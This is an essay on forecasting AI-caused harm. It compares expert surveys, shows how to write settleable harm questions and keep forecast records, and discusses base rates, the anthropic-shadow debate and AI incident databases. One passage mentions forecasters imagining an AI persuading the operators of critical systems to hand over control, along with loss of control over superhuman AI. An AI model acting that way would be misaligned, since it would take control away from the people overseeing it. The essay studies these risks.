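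Readers can easily mistake a forecast about a level of harm for one about a single event. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes the MIT outcome as an event, but the experts rated how likely each level of harm was over five years, and many small losses could add up to such a level. At their 2025 rate, the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would come to about $100 billion over five years, although AI is responsible for only part of them. An expert who added up such losses could reasonably give fraud a high chance of being "catastrophic", while one who imagined a single disaster would give it almost none.

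MIT's headline figures also assume business as usual, meaning that companies and governments add no new safeguards aimed at AI, whereas LEAP's members could expect some. When MIT's experts assumed practical, cost-effective safeguards, their figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. Someone who thought the two futures equally likely would put the risk at about 17%, close to LEAP's 16%. If governments do act, nobody will be able to observe what would have happened under business as usual.

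Reporting a mean instead of a median can also change a result greatly. In an extreme case, ESPAI asked researchers how many years it would take for full automation of all occupations to become 50% likely. The median answer was 70 years, and the mean was about 784,000.

If a fifth of MIT's experts gave each of the 18 risks a 40% chance and everyone else gave 2.5%, the mean would be 10%, as in the headline, but the median would be 2.5%. Such disagreement would also weaken the calculation that produced 85%. If every expert treated the risks as independent, the worried fifth would be virtually certain of at least one catastrophe and the others would put the chance at 37%, so the panel's average would be 49%.

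The respondents differ too. MIT accepted volunteers, and its experts rated only the risks they felt qualified to judge, so 34 to 163 people rated each risk. Specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. When all 272 experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, but it ranked only twentieth in the specialists' severity ratings.

The MIT paper describes its results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose standard, since for a figure of 10% it would allow anything from 1% to 100%. A better test would be to ask MIT's panel LEAP's single question, which specifies 50 deaths and no conditions. Only the gap that remained could come from differences between the two groups of experts.

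## Writing a harm question that can be settled, and recording the answers

MIT's and LEAP's forecasts were hard to compare because they used different thresholds and conditions. Details like these also determine whether anyone can check a forecast against what happened. Harford's example of a forecast too vague to check is a warning that Ruritania may soon face a currency crisis.

"AI will cause a disaster soon" has the same fault, and adding numbers doesn't necessarily fix it. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* (2025), a draft question put up for review, includes a death toll and a ten-year deadline. But its description is only a link to a CNN article, with nothing about how much of the blame must fall on AI or who would decide.

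A question that can be settled needs an event, a threshold, a rule about AI's role, a date, a source of evidence, a judge, and a fallback if the source disappears. LEAP's 2026 question on AI-driven harm is a useful example to work through. The short version covers an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. LEAP's website has more detail, but most readers will see only the short version.

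### The size of the event

The death half of LEAP's threshold is much easier to meet than the damage half. A single bus or small airliner crash that killed 50 people could count, while $100 billion is nearly five times the cybercrime losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025. A cyberattack that did $99 billion of damage would not count if it killed nobody. So the experts' 62% is mostly a forecast about deaths, and a $100 billion disaster would be much rarer.

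Other question writers pair deaths and money differently. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper says the Harvard paper he co-wrote on AI-enabled terrorism covers attacks that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, a question on a play-money prediction market, counts each death as $10 million. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* uses a question by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini and treats a thousand deaths like a billion dollars. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* requires 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. One of the thresholds in the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard of forecasts by AI models, is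 100,000 deaths or $220 billion.

Dividing the money by the deaths gives the damage that each question sets against one death:

| Question | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT's Delphi study | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Carlini's question | 1,000 | $1 billion | $1 million |
| AIRO (one threshold) | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| Manifold's $1 billion question | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
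| Harvard terrorism paper | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Metaculus | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| LEAP | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

The ratio in the last column varies by a factor of 20,000. Because of this difference, events are likely to reach the death threshold first in LEAP's question and the damage threshold first in MIT's. Joining 50 deaths and $100 billion of damage with "or" doesn't imply that they are equally bad.

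Casper's team took its figures from the definitions of critical incidents or risks in certain frontier AI laws. This helps because regulators may have to rule on the same threshold, which would produce an official answer.

Long deadlines create smaller problems. If inflation averages 2.5% a year, $100 billion in 2050 will buy only what $55 billion buys in 2026, so a question open until 2050 should name the year whose prices it uses, as Metaculus does by specifying 2021 dollars. It should also set a cut-off date for counting deaths, since someone injured in December 2050 may die the following spring.

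### The part AI played

The Forecasting Research Institute has described AI's role in three ways within a few months. LEAP's smaller event is "AI-driven", its global catastrophe is "directly caused by AI", and AIRO's has AI as the "proximate cause". Lawyers call a cause proximate when it is close enough to the harm, usually because the harm was foreseeable, to make someone legally responsible. Another common test is whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Manifold's $1 billion question requires both that the incident be a direct consequence of the AI's decisions, actions or output and that it would not have happened without the AI.

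Suppose that a self-driving bus misreads a half-built barrier and drives off a bridge, killing 60 people. Suppose also that a criminal gang uses AI to write attack software in a week instead of three months, then shuts down several hospitals, and 55 patients die. The tests give different answers:

| Test | Bus crash | Hospital attack |
|---|---|---|
| Directly caused by AI | Yes, because the AI was steering | Probably not, because people planned and launched the attack |
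| AI was the proximate cause | Probably, unless the builders' mistake matters more | Disputed, because the gang's decision came between the AI and the deaths |
| Would not have happened without AI | Depends on whether a human driver would have stopped | Depends on whether the hospitals would have fixed the weakness within three months |

The third test doesn't specify what to compare the AI with or how much earlier the harm must have happened, though it seems the most precise. On a literal reading, every crash of a self-driving vehicle passes, because without any AI the bus would have stayed in the depot. The question has to specify a comparison with a human driver, which is the sensible one. In the hospital case, the 55 patients would not have died that week without AI, but a later attack might have killed 55 others. A question writer could require that AI brought the event forward by at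 least a year.

Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute who study causal forecasts with a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on. A cyberattack can't be replayed, so the third test always depends on someone's judgement. A judge can often apply the "directly caused" test using system logs, but that test excludes much of what people fear.

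LEAP's forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted weapons, then transport accidents and deliberate human weaponisation of AI. Many of these routes have a human decision between the AI and the deaths. A judge who read "AI-driven" strictly would therefore be scoring the 62% against a narrower event than many forecasters had in mind.

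Broader criteria seem to raise forecasts considerably. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* compares questions on forecasting sites, including one that requires an AI disaster to kill at least 100,000 people before 2029. Forecasters gave a higher probability to another question that sets the threshold at a million deaths. The post suggests this is because that question also accepts $100 billion of damage and counts misuse and conflict. The damage criterion probably mattered more than the broader causal rule, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

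Carlini's question requires AI to be the "primary cause", and suggests interpreting this as who is legally or morally at fault. This test is attractive because courts already decide fault. But under a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, an AI system could not bear legal responsibility, because responsibility would rest with the companies behind it. If such a bill became law, a judge who read the question literally could never find an AI legally at fault, so it would be more sensible to ask whether the developer was.

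The bill also divides responsibility among developers according to each one's "proximate causal contribution". Courts can split blame like this because they are dividing a sum of money. A yes-or-no question could use the same method by multiplying the number of deaths by AI's share of the blame, but then 120 deaths would count as 48 if AI's share were 40% and as 54 if it were 45%. No investigator could measure AI's share precisely enough to justify choosing one of those figures over the other.

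A more workable rule is based on who did the planning. In February 2025 the creator of Manifold's $1 billion question clarified that a disaster counts if a person tells an AI to cause it without supplying a detailed plan, but not if the AI was only a research assistant. Investigators can often establish who did the planning, and the hospital attack would not count. But the rule would also exclude an attack by a terrorist who learned from a chatbot how to make a pathogen, which is one of the main cases that Casper's phrase "AI-enabled" is meant to cover.

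### Tolls that build up

LEAP's question concerns an event, so 40 robotaxi crashes that killed 60 people in different cities over a year would not count. If one faulty software update caused all 40 crashes on the same afternoon, most people would probably call it a single event, but the question's short wording leaves this unclear.

Carlini's question counts all deaths within three days together, however many separate causes they have. That window would work for a faulty update but would miss an AI-designed virus, which would kill hardly anyone in its first three days.

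AIRO forecasts cumulative harm over many incidents, which captures fraud, medical errors and other damage that never makes the news as a single event. But a running total can rise because a technology is useful. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If AI drove every vehicle and cut deaths by 90%, AI-driven vehicles would still be involved in 4,000 deaths a year, passing a cumulative threshold of 50 in under five days. A cumulative question therefore needs to specify whether it counts all harm involving AI or only the harm beyond what would have happened anyway.

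### Evidence and judges

For a plane crash, the obvious source is the official accident report. Incident databases are another. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) uses incident records to trace how AI led to harm, and a judge would need that sort of reconstruction. But armies may keep their investigations secret, so one of the routes to harm that LEAP's forecasters thought likely could leave no usable report.

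Sources can also change, so a question should name the version of the data that will settle it and record the figure that forecasters saw. Murphy and colleagues showed LEAP's members an estimate that generative AI assisted with 2% of American work hours, taken from an early version of a paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and the team adopted the midpoint, 4.1%. The members' median forecast for 2030 was 18%, nine times the figure they had seen. If they had seen 4.1% and forecast the same multiple, their median would have been about 37%.

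The source chosen to settle a question can disappear. One LEAP question, on democracies sliding into authoritarianism by 2040, relies on a private company's democracy index, which the company could stop publishing. The question writer can guard against this by naming a second source and a person or group to choose a substitute if both fail.

Some disasters would also eliminate whoever is supposed to settle the question. One Manifold question resolves only if AI kills at least a billion people. A commenter said that few people expect Manifold to survive such an event, and suggested asking instead about a sudden disaster in which AI directly causes more than 100 deaths.

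Even with good evidence, someone has to decide how the question resolves. The creator of Manifold's $1 billion question promised not to bet on it, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of candidate forecasting questions, leaves some answers to a "resolution council". A council can handle cases that nobody foresaw, but forecasters then have to predict the council's opinion too. It helps to name the members in advance and exclude anyone who has made a forecast.

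With these repairs, the warning that AI will cause a disaster soon could become:

> Before 1 January 2051, will a single event kill at least 50 people within a year of its start, or do at least $100 billion of direct damage in 2026 dollars, because of what an AI system did or what someone did with its help? The event counts only if it would probably not have happened within the following year if competent people or ordinary software had done the AI's part. Official investigations settle the facts. If none has reported by the end of 2053, three judges, named in advance and with no forecast of their own on the question, decide by majority vote from public evidence.

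The bus crash counts if a competent human driver would have stopped. The hospital attack counts only if the gang would not have succeeded within another year without AI. The robotaxi crashes don't count, and their toll needs a separate question.

### The near miss of 12 June 2026

LEAP's members also forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The survey closed on 10 June 2026. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that President Trump had signed an order earlier that month setting up a voluntary framework for evaluating leading models and getting early access to them.

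On 12 June the US government used its export powers to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to withdraw both models until 1 July. But LEAP's criterion covered only restrictions on release, and Anthropic had already released the models, so the Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the directive didn't count and left the question open.

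If the criterion had read "restrict access to" instead of "restrict the initial public release of", the directive might have settled the question two days after the survey closed, though a judge would still have had to decide whether an export control rests on safety grounds. Most people who wonder whether governments will step in to stop a dangerous model would surely count what happened in June 2026 as a yes.

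The Institute was still right not to count it. An organiser who changes the criteria after seeing the outcome can make almost any forecast look good or bad. Counting it would also have made members who read the question carefully lose out to those who hadn't. It is better to leave the question unchanged, record the near miss beside it and ask a broader question in the next wave.

A bare "no" in the record would omit how the near miss compared with the members' written reasons. Those who expected an early restriction thought the earliest plausible trigger was the powers under the EU's AI Act that would take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a late one argued that governments typically regulate the deployment and use of products, not their release. On 12 June a government intervened sooner than the first group's trigger allowed, but in the way the second group had described.

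OpenAI's GPT-5.6 may be a harder case. Lawfare reports that the company initially limited the model's release at the government's request. That concerns an initial release, but it is unclear whether a government has restricted a company that agrees to a request. The Institute has said it will watch whether events around GPT-5.6 meet its criteria.

### Precise questions and the ones people care about

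Narrowing a question to make it easy to settle can change its subject. A reviewer of RAND's draft question, who would "hate to be right when millions are killed", suggested asking what percentage of countries will adopt AI regulations aimed at preventing at least one type of catastrophe. Someone could settle that question by reading statutes, but a forecaster could answer it correctly while knowing nothing about how dangerous AI is.

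When money or reputation is at stake, loose wording leads people to forecast how a question will be resolved as well as whether the event will happen. Alexander complains that prediction markets are constantly trying to trick users by gaming resolution criteria. A price of 30% might then mean a 10% chance of the event and a 20% chance that something trivial will technically qualify.

LEAP also tried to make a vague question scoreable by asking how its own panel would vote on AI progress. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, recommends asking members directly how likely each level of progress is, and adding separate questions that can be scored. The LEAP team maintained that the error did not affect its main findings. Pairing the questions seems the best available compromise for harm too, because the broad answer shows what people believe and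 the narrow ones give some idea of whether to trust them.

### Annulled questions

Organisers annul a question when they decide that it has no fair answer, and nobody gains or loses. Under the terms of Manifold's $1 billion question, its creator will annul it if the incident falls between an AI disaster and an ordinary software failure.

Annulling ambiguous questions is fair to individual forecasters but can bias the record. Harm questions usually become ambiguous after a disaster, when people disagree about AI's part in it, so annulment mostly removes questions that were close to resolving yes.

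Suppose that forecasters give a 2% chance to each of 1,000 possible AI disasters. In 970 cases nothing happens, in ten AI is plainly to blame, and in 20 AI's role is disputed. A full inquiry would blame AI in half of the disputed cases, so the true rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%, exactly as forecast. If the organisers annul all the disputed cases, the recorded rate is ten in 980, or about 1%, and the forecasters appear to have overestimated the risk by about a factor of two.

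Forecasters who know the rule can adjust for it by giving the probability of a yes *if the question is settled*, which here is also about 1%. Their scores will then be fair, but anyone who quotes the 1% as the chance that AI will cause a disaster will understate it by half.

Organisers can treat annulled questions much as survey researchers treat people who don't respond. They can keep the questions on the list, with the reasons for annulment, and calculate the result first as if all of them had been yes and then as if all had been no. In the example, the rate would lie between 1% and 3%.

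### Keeping the record

The record of a forecast should include the date it was made. On 10 September 2026, AIRO's median for an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 was 6%. In October, Harford reported a figure below 5%. Since AIRO runs every week, its forecast may well have changed in between, but only someone with the dated results can check.

The record should also name the forecasters. AIRO uses the four models that score highest on a capabilities index, one from each family, so the panel changes as companies release new models. In September the forecasts for 2050 ran from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). If a new model that agreed with Opus 5 had replaced GPT-6 Astra, the median would have dropped from 6% to below 4%, even though the danger had not changed.

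Written reasons are worth collecting because they let a later reader distinguish a forecaster who understood the danger from one who guessed well, and see how forecasters interpreted the question. In LEAP's first three waves, experts wrote more than 460,000 words of reasons, an average of 92 words per answer. Each model in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) submits a short rationale and the key sources it relied on.

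Organisers should add revisions to the record without deleting earlier forecasts. Someone who said 5% for three years and 90% on the last day should not be recorded as having said only 90%. Organisers should also keep earlier wordings of the question. Anyone who bet on Manifold's $1 billion question before February 2025 did so without the clarification about research assistants, so their forecasts should stay attached to the earlier wording.

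Finally, the organisers should publish the whole list of questions before any outcome is known, because a success rate depends on which forecasts are counted and when. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades public predictions about AI, records the "loudest" ones. In September 2026 it had 11, of which one had come true, four had failed and six were still open. The success rate among settled forecasts was 20%, but three of the open ones were on track, and if they all come true before any of the others is settled, the rate will be 50%. Forecasts with a deadline can also come true early but can fail only when time runs out. Even the final rate will cover only loud predictions, which people probably notice because they are bold. A cautious forecast in 2016 that radiologists would still have jobs in 2021 would have been right, but it is unlikely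 to appear on such a list.

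## Finding a base rate for harms that are new or have never happened

Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable cases, called the reference class. Car insurers who used different reference classes for the same driver would probably reach estimates within about 20% of each other. Even crude forecasts based on history can be hard to beat. In XPT, forecasts that assumed no change did better than individual participants.

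The choice of reference class matters more for more unusual events. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor quote Tetlock on forecasting in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, all of which have happened many times. A global catastrophe caused by AI has never happened either, and people disagree much more about what it resembles.

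### Counting years without a catastrophe

If an event has never happened, its past frequency is zero, but few people would conclude that it can't happen. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to avoid that conclusion. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is the same unknown number *p* every year, and that before seeing any evidence a forecaster considers every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance of *n* clean years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Weighting each value of *p* by that chance and taking the average gives the probability of a catastrophe next year:

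∫ *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

Under the same rule, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). The table applies both formulas to an AI-caused global catastrophe from three starting points. The upper bound is the yearly chance of catastrophe that would have left only a 5% chance of no catastrophe since the starting point.

| Counting starts in | Clean years | Chance next year | 95% upper bound on the yearly chance | At least one by the end of 2100 |
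|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field | 70 | 1.4% | 4.2% | 51% |
| 2012, when deep learning took off | 14 | 6.3% | 19% | 83% |
| Late 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT | 4 | 17% | 53% | 94% |

The starting date alone changes next year's estimate by a factor of 12. (Counting months instead of years matters far less, raising the 17% to 20%.) The AI programs of the 1950s couldn't have killed a tenth of humanity however badly they went wrong, so the lack of a catastrophe in that era is almost no evidence about the risk now, which is a good reason to start later. But starting in 2022 leaves only four years of evidence, too little to rule out a yearly chance of 50%. The systems of 2035 may also be as different from today's as today's are from those of 2012, in which case even the last four years are a poor guide to the risk then.

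The figures for 2100 are far above LEAP's 5%, mainly because the rule starts by assuming that every yearly chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely. That makes the chance of catastrophe in the first year one half, and hardly anyone believes it was that high in 1957. Suppose instead that a forecaster starts at 1% a year and holds that view as firmly as if they had already seen 98 years without a catastrophe. After four more such years, Laplace's rule gives them 1/104, or 0.96%. With so short a record, the result depends almost entirely on what the forecaster assumed at the start.

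A forecaster can also count technologies instead of years. If 24 earlier technologies were comparable with AI (an invented figure) and none caused a global catastrophe, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1 in 26, or about 4%, for AI's whole future rather than for a single year. People who think AI will be more like a new species than a new technology use the animals that died out after humans arrived as their reference class, and get a much higher probability. Choosing between these classes means deciding what sort of thing AI is, which is most of what the two sides disagree about.

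### Whether survivors can trust a clean record

Nobody would survive human extinction to record it, so it can never appear in the historical record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who judge such risks by the past therefore underestimate them. The "shadow" is the set of disasters that can't appear in anyone's past.

Their simplest model has a supervolcano that erupts in a given period with probability *P*, after which humanity survives with probability *Q*. They take *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1. Imagine 1,100 planets in this position. On 550 of them the volcano stays quiet. It erupts on the other 550, and people survive on only 55. That leaves 605 inhabited planets, of which 55, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past. A survivor who took 1 in 11 as the chance of an eruption would be too low by a factor of 5.5. In general the factor is

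(1 − *P* + *PQ*) ÷ *Q*

which grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that a historical record should give no confidence at all about events that would certainly kill everyone.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the shadow is irrelevant to estimating risk. He accepts that survivors will tend to find unusually few eruptions in their past, but points out that surviving for a long time is itself evidence that eruptions are rare. He concludes that the two effects cancel out.

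Suppose a planet with the same volcano has survived 22 periods with two eruptions, and its inhabitants want to know whether the true chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 11, the frequency they have observed, or 1 in 2. Given that they survived, a record of only two eruptions is about 15 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But surviving all 22 periods is about 79,000 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 11. Together, the evidence favours 1 in 11 by about 5,000 to 1, the same odds as for a coin that landed heads twice in 22 tosses.

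The argument for a shadow gets much of its appeal from comparisons like a fishing net with six-inch holes, which would catch only big fish whatever else was in the pond. Thomas replies that this works only because the size of the holes doesn't depend on which fish are in the pond. If someone had designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, its big holes would be good evidence that there were no small fish. Human survival is more like the second net, because it depends on how dangerous the planet is. Thomas also imagines a Martian, safe from Earth's volcanoes, who reads Earth's history. She should estimate the volcanic risk in the ordinary way, and someone on Earth with the same facts should reach the same estimate.

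Others had made similar objections. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, by Toby Crisford, replaces extinction with a catastrophe that permanently turns the sky from blue to green, to test whether it matters that extinction leaves no observers. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* applies the question to a human-made danger. If the Cold War had either a 99% or a 10% chance of ending in nuclear extinction, and both seemed equally likely beforehand, people who survived it should lower the probability that the chance was 99% from 50% to 1.1%.

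A weak version of the shadow might survive. Commenting on an Effective Altruism Forum post that shared Thomas's paper (Rose, 2024), Trammell considered a planet whose yearly risk was equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10. After one safe year, both of the leading theories of how to reason from one's own existence lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 36%. A full-strength shadow would leave it at 50%, and Trammell knew of nobody who defended a theory with that result. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found that with two planets, one of the theories gives 38.5%, slightly more than the 36% for one planet.

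Thomas seems to have the stronger argument, but the dispute matters little for AI. Ćirković and colleagues write mainly about natural hazards, and say that deep history is generally a poor source of information about human-made ones. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave enough survivors to record it, so the anthropic shadow could matter only for extinction. Even there, the record is too short for the correction to be large. Four years without extinction are about 1.5 times as likely if the yearly risk is 1% as if it is 10%. Someone who accepts Thomas's argument should shift their odds toward 1% by that factor, while someone who believes in a full-strength shadow shouldn't shift them at all.

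Despite this dispute, the warning against using a past frequency of zero still holds, for a simpler reason. Trammell notes that zero is always too low an estimate for something that can happen, just as a month without rain doesn't make rain impossible. Forecasters can instead start from a reasonable estimate and lower it the longer the event doesn't happen, as Laplace's rule does.

### Counting smaller harms

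Databases already record AI harms short of catastrophe. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. People submit reports, mostly from the press, and human editors check whether AI was sufficiently involved. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review by Stanford's AI institute, the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses software to gather incidents from news in many languages. It recorded 435 in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database did in the whole of 2025.

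Two careful projects can differ this much because most harms never reach a database. Someone has to notice the harm and connect it to AI, a journalist has to report it, someone has to submit the story, and an editor has to accept it. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that people submit only a very small fraction of the incidents covered in the media, almost all of them from articles in English. A single prolific submitter often adds most of the reports on an incident. One said they stopped when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when they ran out of time. The number of reports on an incident is therefore a poor measure of how much attention it got, let alone how serious it was.

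Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that a raw count mixes together:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

The database's count rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. As an invented example, if the use of AI doubled over the same period and the share of harms recorded stayed the same, harm per use fell by 22%. If use doubled but press attention instead raised the share recorded by 30%, harm per use fell by 40%. The count could have risen whether AI became safer, became more dangerous or stayed the same.

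Attention can bias the trend in either direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that public interest in AI increases reporting as use grows, which makes use and harm look more closely linked than they are. As AI becomes routine, however, journalists may stop covering failures they would once have reported, and the count may understate the harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that databases typically date incidents by when someone reported them, which can be months after they happened. The paper corrects for the usual delay and uses Google search trends to help distinguish a real change in risk from a burst of publicity.

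Mengesha and colleagues work through one harm in detail: conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them. The trend depends heavily on what they count.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | About 10 times as many |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
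| Individual harms in the OECD monitor, without duplicates and general articles | 1 | 4 | 4 times as many |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Estimated harmful share of conversations seeking support | 60% | 33% | Nearly halved |

The estimates in the last two rows come largely from OpenAI's figures on how often ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal intent and how well its models respond. Mengesha and colleagues assume that other chatbots resemble ChatGPT, which may be wrong for the companion apps popular with teenagers. Allowing for such errors, they estimate a 59% probability that chatbots became safer per conversation while reaching more people, and a 10% probability that both use and harm per use grew. Most of the remaining 31% covers trends too weak or uncertain to classify. Even so, the databases contained only a handful of an estimated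 few million cases, so their totals can't be used as a base rate for this harm.

Base rates for deliberate harms are even harder to find, because attackers don't report their attempts and failed attacks go unnoticed. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't classify the trend for either cyberattacks or deepfake scams. This is a problem for LEAP, whose forecasters named cyberattacks among the most likely routes to a major AI-driven harm.

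New laws won't fill the gap soon. The EU requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but nobody is required to combine or publish the reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a few leading developers and the most serious events, and the reports are not made public. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction had a reporting requirement specifically for AI incidents.

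### The 2030 projection

In January 2026, a team used statistical models fitted to the AI Incident Database to project that the number of incidents recorded each year would be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030. The team's main model assumes that the expected count multiplies by a constant factor every year, except that the factor changed around 2021. Simulating thousands of possible futures then turns the uncertainty in that factor into a range.

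A rise of 6 to 11 times over five years means growth of 43% to 62% a year. Growth from 2024 to 2025 was 55%, so the projection mostly continues the recent trend. The team tested its method by predicting the counts for 2022 to 2024 from earlier data. The model didn't beat a simple recent average every year, but it did much better than the average in 2024, when the count surged. The three test years all fell during a boom, so they can't show how the model would do if growth slowed.

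The team also acknowledges that the model has no ceiling, although growth should level off once AI is everywhere, and that it ignores new laws. One person compiled half the reports in the database. The forecast explicitly covers only recorded incidents. Starting from 362, it implies about 2,200 to 4,000 a year, and at the upper end the editors would have to process 11 a day. The count will fall short if they can't keep up, however much harm AI does, and could overshoot within a year if they automate the work, as the OECD has. The projection is a sound basis for planning the database's staffing, but predicting how many people AI will hurt also requires an estimate of how the share of harms recorded will change.

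### The case against extinction probabilities

Asteroid researchers can estimate the chance of an impact large enough to end civilisation because they have seen thousands of small impacts, and physics connects an asteroid's size to the frequency and force of its impact. Nothing similar connects a wrongful arrest or a chatbot's bad advice to the loss of control over a superhuman AI, so forecasters don't know how much, if at all, more of these incidents would raise the chance of losing control.

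The lack of a base rate is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable for policy. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is induction from past cases, but they find no case close enough. They consider animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, and argue that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

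A deductive forecast uses a reliable model of how the event comes about. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Sherlock Holmes, who estimates a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of busts for a hidden jewel. Some forecasters have modelled the arrival of human-level AI by estimating how much computation a human brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions in these models far shakier than the ones behind asteroid forecasts, and the models don't address loss of control.

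The remaining option is subjective judgement. In XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower than that. Participants' written reasons contained no special evidence or models that would settle the matter. Some imagined AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control, and others imagined it cooling the planet because computers run better in the cold. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's past accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because someone who was good at predicting elections wouldn't be believable about an alien landing. In the preface to the 2026 reissue, they write that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024.

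They also give reasons to expect the estimates to be too high, and deliberately set aside reasons to expect them to be too low. They justify this by arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a defensible principle for a government, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk.

### Deciding without a base rate

In AI Impacts' account of its survey methods, Katja Grace responds to this kind of criticism by arguing that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that rushes a technology or carefully regulates it is betting on how large the benefits and harms will be. When no reliable model exists, she argues, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She thinks readers should treat the survey's numbers as rough estimates and respond by studying the problem. She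 also thinks they shouldn't act on the exact figures, and her critics nearly agree with her on that.

Narayanan and Kapoor make such a bet themselves. They write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting under the essay asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. Their more cautious recommendation, to choose policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible, doesn't require such an estimate.

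A missing base rate is not evidence that a risk is low. In 1944 nobody had ever died in a nuclear attack, but people could not have used this to predict what would happen in 1945. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million needs to justify that number just as much as someone who says 10%, because neither has a reference class to draw on.

Another reader of the essay raised the harder problem that AI risk has no natural baseline. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike by assuming that nobody will try to deflect it, and climate scientists can estimate warming by assuming no effort to cut emissions. But AI exists only because people build it, and making it do what its users want is part of making a product that sells. A forecast that leaves out safety work therefore describes a world nobody expects, and one that includes it depends on a guess about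 how much will be done.

Rough estimates can still be useful for ranking dangers. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Rose Hadshar compares the estimates of XPT's superforecasters with those of the philosopher Toby Ord, whose figures cover a slightly broader kind of catastrophe and run to 2120.

| Cause of extinction or existential catastrophe | Superforecasters, by 2100 | Ord, by 2120 |
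|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Natural causes | 0.0043% | 0.01% |

They differ by a factor of 26 on AI but rank the three dangers in the same order. The order depends on the question, though. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and AI a 2.13% chance. They ranked AI first for extra money, but by the end of the tournament they gave nuclear weapons the largest share of a hypothetical $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on such risks.

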